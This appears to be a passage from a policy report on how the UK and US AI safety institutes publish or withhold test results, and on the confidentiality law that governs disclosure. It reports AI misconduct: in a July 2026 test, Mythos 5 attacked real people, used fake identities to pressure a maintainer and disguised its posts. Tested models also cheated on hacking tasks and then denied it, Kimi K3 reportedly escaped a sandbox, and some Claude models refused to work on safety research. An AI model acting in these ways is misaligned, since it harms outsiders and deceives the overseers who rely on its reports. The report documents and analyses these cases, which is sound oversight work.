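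UK AISI has more freedom, as its evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows that it can publish bad news about a named company's safeguards. But OpenAI may have agreed to that publication. Outsiders cannot check whether UK AISI is allowed to contradict a company against its wishes, because the terms on which it receives confidential material are mostly not public. The British government also refuses to say which companies have given it early access to their latest models, so UK AISI would struggle to correct even a false claim that it had tested something.

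In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's reply to its critics left the impression that UK AISI had tested the model before release. The institute is not known to have corrected that impression. This suggests that a company can mislead the public about the institute's work without the institute stepping in. It does not show that the institute would tolerate a lie, because Google's reply contained no false statement.

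An institute that publicly corrected a developer might also reasonably worry about being left out of testing the developer's next model. Even a close partner can leave UK AISI out, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

An institute might prefer to complain privately, and that can work. Two days after publishing the Mythos and Fable card, Anthropic amended it to credit an outside organisation, CAIS, for its part in a virology test. Nobody has said whether CAIS asked for the change, but an institute could obtain a correction in the same way. Readers would not learn that anyone had objected, though, and if the company refused, they would not see a correction either.

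In his review of Gemini 3, Mowshowitz proposed that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports take longer. UK AISI could state in one sentence that a card describes the institute's findings fairly, without revealing any attack method or trade secret. But that statement would be informative only if the institute were free to withhold it and readers knew when it had done so.

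## What the institutes have published in their own name since 2025

An institute that publishes its own findings chooses the wording, and readers can hold it to that wording. Both institutes have done this since 2025, UK AISI mostly on closed American models and CAISI mostly on Chinese ones. Readers have to take more on trust in UK AISI's reports, because hardly anyone else can test a model offered only to invited partners, or read the private reasoning it produced while attacking a third party's software.

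### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute received some of the systems before the public did, or with different safeguards. Its charts therefore include results that no outsider could have obtained, but readers cannot tell which ones.

By then the best models could complete 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could finish without help, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

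According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI revised the eight-month doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the new trend predicted. At the revised rate, tasks get nearly six times as long in a year, rather than nearly three times.

The institute said it did not label models or companies because it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Readers lose the most from this choice in the chapter on safeguards. Red-teamers broke one leading system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and a new attack. Some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute attributed such differences mainly to how much effort companies had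 put into their defences. It therefore knew which companies had made little effort but did not tell its readers. The chapter does name OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of companies that had added new layers of protection.

The reasons for not naming the chatbot in the anthrax test apply here too, but less strongly, because an attacker could have found the weakest systems in minutes.

Leaving out names may also have made it easier to publish findings on biology, which UK AISI had withheld from both joint reports of 2024. The institute has since disclosed that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for viral recovery, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was probably large, though its exact size was uncertain.

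One claim in the report comes close to an attestation. The institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests to look for models that underperformed on purpose, and found none that reasoned openly about doing so. Outsiders cannot read those transcripts, so they have to rely on the institute. The claim is at least precise, and the institute acknowledged its main weakness, that models might underperform in ways the monitor cannot detect.

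The institute also admitted that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often has no access to fine-tuning, which it had asked for in 2024.

UK AISI planned to publish regular editions, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no second edition up to 26 October 2026.

### Named tests of closed models

After the joint report on o1, UK AISI seems to have waited eleven months before devoting another report to named closed models. *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It examines whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet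 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research. Anthropic later mentioned such refusals in its own report and credited the institute with observing them. This is a rare case where readers can compare a developer's account of an institute's finding with the original, and the two agree.

The institutes' tests in 2026 were mostly about hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' suspicion that these abilities were exaggerated. Most sceptics could not try the model, so a government tester's results mattered more than they would have for a publicly available model.

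UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model attempted each of a set of separate challenges five times. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about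 its ability to attack the industrial ones.

UK AISI judged that Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, could attack small, weakly defended networks from the inside. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. The results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but they do not show whether the danger justified restricting the model. The post gives the number of attempts and the computing budget for each model, but not the dates on which UK AISI had access to Mythos Preview or whether Anthropic saw the text before publication.

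A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (results quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with much confidence. Still, a reader who relied on the April post would have thought Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", but by mid-May the newer version had done so.

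Around the end of April, UK AISI also published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, the second model to finish one of its ranges. In July it reported the results of testing five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), and most did not admit it when asked.

Two days later, UK AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Customers never see these monitors, so this work is more closely related to what companies withhold than any hacking score is. But the institute's description doesn't name any company.

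UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is a harsher assessment of a single product, with a title that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to dislike. A supply-chain attack means planting malicious code in software that the real target will later install. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters against hacking switched off, and published the findings on 28 September. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside its task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

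### The test that went wrong in July 2026

UK AISI had started looking for such attacks because real ones had happened during its own testing. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The models were supposed to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In ten runs they acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions.

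| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

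UK AISI disclosed several of its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the models internet access without telling them to leave outsiders alone, and had been too slow to reconsider that access as models improved. In a number of runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, so the model wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. But the institute said the faulty set-up could not fully explain what happened, because in some runs a model attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed.

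No one was monitoring the test with purpose-built tools. The attacks began on 25 July and were exposed by a general security alert on 28 July. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. UK AISI nevertheless wrote that it exists to uncover such behaviour by "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". That description is generous, since strangers received malicious files during the experiment, but the institute published the awkward facts in the same text, so readers can judge for themselves. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* has a harsh title but calls the 35-page technical report "admirably thorough".

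UK AISI then searched its records for similar cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by then.

Anthropic's early comments drew attention to the test. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, contrasts the British case with three of Anthropic's own incidents. A misconfigured test had accidentally given Claude models internet access in those incidents, whereas UK AISI had given Mythos 5 access on purpose.

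#### The two accounts of October

On 23 October the institute and the company each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had done it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's analysis.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) begins with an obvious excuse for the model's attack. During the attack, the model had stated that the maintainer was a simulated character and so a legitimate target. If the evidence had supported this claim, the attack would have been an honest mistake.

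To test this, they used the summaries that a model works from when the full record of a task gets too long. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would hurt anyone.

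After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even after 16, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. They acknowledged that such an instruction would normally come from the user, not from a summary, but still found the result concerning.

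The researchers also studied the model's arguments. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. The inference is invalid, because a human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. If Mythos 5 had just been reasoning badly, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers therefore called this "motivated reasoning" and said the likely motive was to complete the task.

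Finally, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output described the results it was receiving as fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had treated them as real.

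In this investigation, the researchers vouch for more hidden material than in anything else either institute is known to have published. They had the full written reasoning of all eight models, which came from two competing companies. The transcripts of the incident contain sensitive information, so only a few people at UK AISI and Anthropic could read them unredacted. Järviniemi and colleagues say all their results rest on the unredacted versions, but the excerpts they printed have gaps marked by brackets. The institute was at least partly responsible for the redactions, and it has a motive to shift blame from its test to the model. It is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review, which should reduce that concern.

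Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with UK AISI that Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of 43 runs and that real people and organisations were affected. By October the company was blaming the model as well as the test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's view of the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

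Each account also includes material the other lacks. Anthropic devoted a chapter to the eight less serious runs, whereas UK AISI's October investigation concentrates on the worst one. UK AISI supplied a comparison with OpenAI's models based on those models' full reasoning, which Anthropic could hardly have obtained from a competitor. In August, UK AISI had also given the fuller account of its own errors. Neither the institute nor the public has the training information that would settle why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but described their evidence as indirect.

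Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders much less often, but the accounts reportedly also differ on whether the problem has gone away. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the drop came from better training or from the newer models being more aware of being tested. UK AISI says it cannot tell. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. The explanation matters to a customer deciding whether to trust a newer model, but someone who read only that attack rates had fallen would not know it was in question.

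The agreement between the two accounts is good evidence because UK AISI would have looked better if the model alone had been at fault, and Anthropic would have looked better if the test alone had been. It is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be, because the teams discussed their findings with each other before publishing.

### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI's public reports since 2025 have mainly covered Chinese models. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the same evaluation.

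That contrast is a fair warning to a business that wants to build a product on DeepSeek. It is a poorer guide to what criminals can do because, as the AI Security Institute pointed out in the Trends Report, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals cheaply. The same is true of American open-weight models. A high refusal rate would have made DeepSeek's model somewhat less convenient to misuse, but hardly safe to publish.

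CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Outsiders could measure both models too. UK AISI did so that summer and found them about as good at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In July, the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, and that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations" in their tests. The quoted words come from a letter to the commerce secretary by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), published on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

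Others could check most of what the institutes claim in reports like these. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters, any competent laboratory could attack the model's safeguards and publish a correction if the institutes were wrong. Khanna's letter also cites an outside researcher who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment was briefly more useful because the institutes published it when Moonshot had promised to release the parameters but had not yet done so.

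A report that CAISI had found no backdoor in a foreign system would be harder to check. Nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so readers would have to trust that CAISI had searched thoroughly.

Citing press reports, Khanna complained mainly that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna belongs to the opposition and had a political interest in the matter, but it was reasonable to ask about the omission. CAISI may have stopped running the tests, or it may have run them and not published the results. To fill this gap, a university could ask a downloaded model about Tiananmen Square and publish the answers. If CAISI had left out similar findings on an unreleased American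 model, nobody outside could have replaced them.

### How many tests led to a named report

The institutes have occasionally published totals of their work. The table compares these totals with the number of reports mainly about named, closed American models. That number excludes papers that introduce a new benchmark and give some models' scores as examples, and reports that focus on Chinese models and use American ones for comparison.

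| Institute | Year | Running total of tests | Named reports on closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2024 | 16 models by November | 2, both joint |
| UK AISI | 2025 | More than 30 models by December | 1 |
| UK AISI | 2026 | No known total | At least 5 by 26 October |
| CAISI | 2024 | No known total | 2, both joint |
| CAISI | 2025 | No known total | None known |
| CAISI | 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May | None known |

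UK AISI's five reports in 2026 are its evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and its two accounts of the July incident. The count excludes its May update on Mythos Preview because that post was mainly about the general trend in hacking ability.

UK AISI's totals include models that were open or already public, and CAISI's may too, so the table does not show how many pre-release tests went unreported. But UK AISI published more named reports in the first ten months of 2026 than in the previous two years combined, while CAISI is not known to have published any since December 2024.

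In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered CAISI to stop publishing assessments. That may explain CAISI's silence since then, but not its silence in the eighteen months before. The order also didn't end CAISI's work on Chinese models, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July and is its latest model assessment with a known date. The GLM-5.2 assessment may be slightly more recent, and it was still the news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in late November.

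## Legal duties of confidence and the dependence on voluntary access

The June 2026 order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments was a policy, and a later administration could withdraw it. In other cases, laws or contracts that officials cannot set aside at will prevent disclosure. Officials also often stay silent by choice, which is hard to recognise because ministers tend to explain the silence in terms that sound legal.

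In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, declined to tell Parliament which companies had given UK AISI early access, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". On 12 October he told MPs that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The law evidently does not always forbid a minister to name a model under test, although Google may have agreed to this disclosure and other companies may have objected in January.

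UK AISI also chose to leave company names out of its Trends Report, and explained why. Withholding its 2024 biology findings was less clearly a choice. The findings came from its own tests, so the law of confidence alone would have been a weak reason to withhold them, but a contract could have required the developers' consent to publish. The clearest example of information the institute is not allowed to pass on is the design of Anthropic's filters, which Anthropic shared so that testers could attack the filters.

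Much therefore depends on contracts that neither government has published. When NIST announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements, it mentioned classified testing and flexible drafting, but not confidentiality or who must approve publication.

### American law

The main American restriction is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code. The official text, published by GovInfo, forbids federal employees to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", information relating to a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". An employee who violates it faces a fine, up to a year in jail or both, and must be dismissed, according to PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*.

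The Act's phrase "style of work" could cover almost anything a developer tells CAISI. The Act also applies to information that officials gain through "any examination or investigation", so CAISI's own test results are not automatically exempt.

The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property* explains that prosecutors must prove the employee disclosed confidential information. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court also held that the employee must have known the information was confidential. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement data, shows two in the 2026 fiscal year. For most officials, certain dismissal after a conviction is probably as strong a deterrent as the jail term.

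The Trade Secrets Act prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot authorise a disclosure just by adopting a policy that favours it. The agency needs a statute, or a rule that has the force of law and rests on a power Congress granted. The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but they can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release their information. CAISI has no statute of its own, so it would have trouble showing that it may publish a developer's secrets over the developer's objection.

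The separate federal law on stealing trade secrets adds little, because it does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a government body (CustomsMobile, *Exceptions to prohibitions*). It would matter only if some other law already barred the disclosure.

#### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions. Exemption 4, reproduced in the *Statutory Appendix* filed in the Argus Leader case, covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential business information that the government has "obtained from a person".

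*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores were taking in food stamps. Courts had usually asked whether releasing such figures would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually treats it as private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

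An AI developer would usually meet this standard easily, because it keeps its safeguard designs private and would be unlikely to share them without a promise of confidentiality. The standard doesn't require weighing the company's interest against the public's. But a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects before withholding information, and courts have disagreed about how strict this requirement is under Exemption 4.

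The exemption is weaker for CAISI's own findings, because it covers only information the government obtained "from a person", and a federal agency does not count as one. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), an appeals court rejected the Federal Reserve's use of Exemption 4 for details of its emergency loans, because the Fed had generated those details itself by making the loans. A journalist could make the same argument about a score that CAISI measured, though CAISI would reply that the score reveals something about the model the developer shared with it.

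#### Research agreements

CAISI could give a stronger reply if its agreements with developers were cooperative research and development agreements. Section 3710a of title 15, the opening of which appears in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, lets federal laboratories sign these with companies. Subsection (c)(7) forbids disclosure of confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. This protection can last up to five years, which is longer than either institute has existed.

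It is unclear whether the protection in section 3710a applies to the US institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST used agreements under that section for the consortium of companies and researchers set up alongside the institute. But it called the 2024 arrangements with the two developers memoranda of understanding, and a government spokesperson used the same term for the renegotiated versions. A memorandum does not gain the section's protection just by covering research.

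### British law

Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. Specific criminal laws protect classified information, but ordinary commercial secrets fall mainly under the civil duty of confidence, which judges developed case by case. The usual starting point is *Coco v A. N. Clark* (1968), which requires a company to show that the information was confidential in nature, that the recipient got it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission, normally to the company's detriment. A confidentiality agreement makes the duty explicit and may extend it.

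Unlike an American court, a British court may excuse a breach of confidence in the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees had given a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on a police breathalyser. Although the company had done nothing criminal, the Court of Appeal allowed publication because people might have been convicted on inaccurate readings.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI as part of a government department, and two of the Act's exemptions matter most here. Section 41 exempts information obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could sue over. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice somebody's commercial interests.

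| Rule | What it protects | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from a person | None |
| US section 3710a, if it applies | A research partner's confidential information, and some joint results for up to five years | None |
| UK section 41 | Information obtained from others in confidence | Yes, and if the interests balance, the information stays secret |
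| UK section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm commercial interests | Yes, and if the interests balance, the department must release it |

The British exemptions differ when the public interests for and against disclosure are equally strong. Information stays confidential under section 41, which takes its test from the law of confidence and so requires the person who wants to disclose it to justify doing so. Section 43 favours disclosure in the same situation because the department has to justify secrecy.

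### An official who knows that a redacted claim is false

Suppose a developer states in a confidential report that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, then blacks out that sentence in the public version. A government tester who has read the confidential report runs her own tests under the conditions the developer described, and a third of such requests get through. She wants to publish a one-sentence statement that the redacted claim about the filter is false.

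In the United States, publishing the line would be legally risky even though it contains no number or design, because it relates to a company's process and she could write it only because her job gave her access to the claim. She might argue that a company has no legitimate interest in keeping a falsehood secret. But the Trade Secrets Act has no public-interest defence, and she would have to make that argument as a defendant in a criminal trial. CAISI could publish the line safely if the developer consented, or if it could find authority with the force of law to do so.

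CAISI could instead publish her measurement without mentioning the redacted claim. Once the product was on sale, any customer could make the same measurement, so the company would struggle to call the result confidential. Readers would learn that the filter leaked, but not that its maker had told the government otherwise. She could also report the whole matter to the Commerce Department's inspector general, since federal whistleblower law protects such reports when they concern a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The public would then have to wait for the inspector general to act.

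UK AISI would have a reasonable chance of defending the line in a British court. The company could show a duty of confidence, and the institute would answer that the public was relying on a safeguard that did not work, as motorists had relied on the breath test. The line would not give much help to an attacker or a competitor. A judge would probably ask whether the institute had first told the company and given it time to correct the report, and whether telling ministers would have been enough. An official who published the line alone would be in a weaker position and could lose her job even if she was right.

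The contract could change the legal position. A clause allowing the institute to say whether a redacted claim is accurate would count as consent in both countries. A clause requiring the developer's approval for every publication would make the British defence harder to establish but would not remove it, because courts can refuse to enforce confidentiality terms when doing so would harm the public interest.

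### Requests for the agreements and results

Neither institute is publicly known to have answered a freedom of information request for its agreements with developers or its unpublished results. Such a request would be worth making, especially for the agreements' clauses on publication, and Britain looks like the better place to try.

UK AISI's department could not easily rely on section 41, because a tribunal decided in 2006 that a contract negotiated between Derry City Council and Ryanair was not information that one had "obtained" from the other. The department would probably have to use section 43 and show that releasing a particular clause was likely to harm someone's commercial interests. This is plausible for a clause describing a filter, but much less so for one about who approves a press release. The department could also claim an exemption for national security.

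Narayan's refusal in January was a reply to a parliamentary question, and none of these tests apply to such replies. To refuse a request under the Act, the department would have to name an exemption and explain how it had weighed the public interest. The requester could then appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator.

### The argument from voluntary access

These laws leave the institutes room to say more than they do, especially about their own measurements. The main argument against using that room is commercial:

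1. Developers decide whether to give the institutes access.
2. They would share less if an institute published findings without their consent.
3. Early access prevents more harm than publication does.
4. So the institutes should mostly keep quiet.

Concern about losing voluntary access has influenced British policy. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end UK AISI's early access to American systems, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. They presumably worry that unwelcome publications could have the same effect.

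### Whether access has to be voluntary

Access is voluntary in law in both Britain and the United States, but less so in practice in the latter. Developers may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has put export controls on Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Britain has far less leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The cross-party committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

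Parliament could fill the first gap by making access compulsory. Developers could then no longer withhold models to punish an institute for publishing, unless they left the British market.

#### The promised frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto, which proposed binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new Labour government's programme, referred to "appropriate legislation". More than two years later, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

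In a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to ruling one out when he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models". Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

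As of early December 2026, the bill has not appeared, and a senior minister has rejected the part that would matter most to UK AISI.

#### The clause in the cyber bill

On 19 October, the government sought some related powers by tabling an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

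One critic, Smith (2026), read the amendment much more broadly. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

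If Smith is right, ministers asked for compulsory testing powers in October and argued against compulsory testing in December. The two positions are consistent if the government could use the power at its discretion, over particular risks to essential services, while Reynolds was rejecting a duty that would apply before every release. The secondary legislation will probably decide how far the power goes. MPs considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

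#### Would compulsion drive the models away?

Some evidence supports Reynolds's fear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Among many other rules, the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Even if those rules together explain the whole four-point difference, most models still reach the EU.

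The comparison is imperfect because it concerns releases to customers, not early copies for government testers, and it cannot isolate the effect of the access power. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so it is easier to abandon. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would work on a company that wanted British customers, but less well on one content to launch there a few months late.

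Compulsory access would also not guarantee that the public learned anything, because British regulators that can demand documents often work under strict secrecy rules. Under Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002, for instance, competition officials can commit a crime if they disclose what they learn about a business for a purpose the Act does not permit. A frontier AI law on that model would give UK AISI access to more information but leave it less free to disclose it. Parliament would have to add a power to publish for the institute to act as a public witness.

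### Whether publication costs access

The best evidence that developers punish publication is Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The news came only weeks after the institute had published its report on the July incident, but this timing is weak evidence of punishment. In October, Anthropic and the institute published coordinated analyses of the same incident, which a company trying to punish the institute would be unlikely to do. Narayan also said in an October statement that ministers had been working with "the labs and the US government" to retain early access, which suggests that the companies' displeasure was at most part of the problem.

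OpenAI's conduct, however, suggests that a developer may keep granting access after critical findings. After UK AISI reported breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI still let it test GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before release. By early December, after its harsh report on GPT-6 Astra, the institute had also found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin. So OpenAI and the institute were apparently still working together, unless the institute tested the tools as an ordinary customer.

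Private reviewers have had a similar experience. METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports and later obtained better terms from the company for disclosing what it had seen.

Publishing nothing has also failed to secure access. Most of the leading companies were reportedly holding back early access in the spring of 2024, before UK AISI had published a report on any named model. A promise never to publish would not have settled the companies' worries about leaks and delays.

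All this evidence is limited because the developers may have consented to every report. An institute that wants to keep its access will tend to publish only what companies will accept. So although developers have tolerated bad news about their products, it is unknown whether they would accept publication over a veto, or disclosure of how their filters work.

### Whether early access prevents more harm

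Early access lets the institutes warn developers privately. Such warnings led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic to redesign its filters. Publishing the attacks before these fixes would have helped criminals more than customers.

But private warnings work only if the developer acts on them. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet knowing that familiar jailbreaks worked on it. Publication can help because customers, competitors and MPs can press a company to fix problems it would otherwise leave. It also reaches people the developer has no reason to warn, such as businesses choosing between two products.

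Even if early access is worth much more, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose it prevents ten units of harm and publication prevents one, and that losing access would end both benefits. An institute that keeps quiet prevents ten units. An institute that publishes prevents eleven, reduced by the chance *d* that publishing costs it access. Publishing is better as long as

(1 − *d*) × 11 > 10,

which holds when *d* is below one in eleven, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the size of the risk to access matters as much as the value of access. An official who wants silence has to argue that the risk is large, and the record so far gives little support for that where ordinary test results are concerned.

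The risk also varies with what the institute publishes. An institute that described a filter's weak point could easily lose the developer's trust, and the disclosure would be dangerous anyway. Confirming that a redacted passage matches the company's public summary should carry almost no risk if the company has been honest. The institutes could ask for the right to make such statements when they negotiate access, as METR did, and a company that refused would at least have to give its reasons to a government.

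## National security secrecy and relations between London and Washington

Developers have trade secrets, and governments keep secrets too. During 2026 the American government reportedly told its testers to stop publishing, and it kept its new rules for reviewing models secret. It then asked two American companies to make British testers wait. Official documents confirm some of these steps, but the evidence for others is what unnamed officials told journalists.

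### The deleted notice and Executive Order 14409

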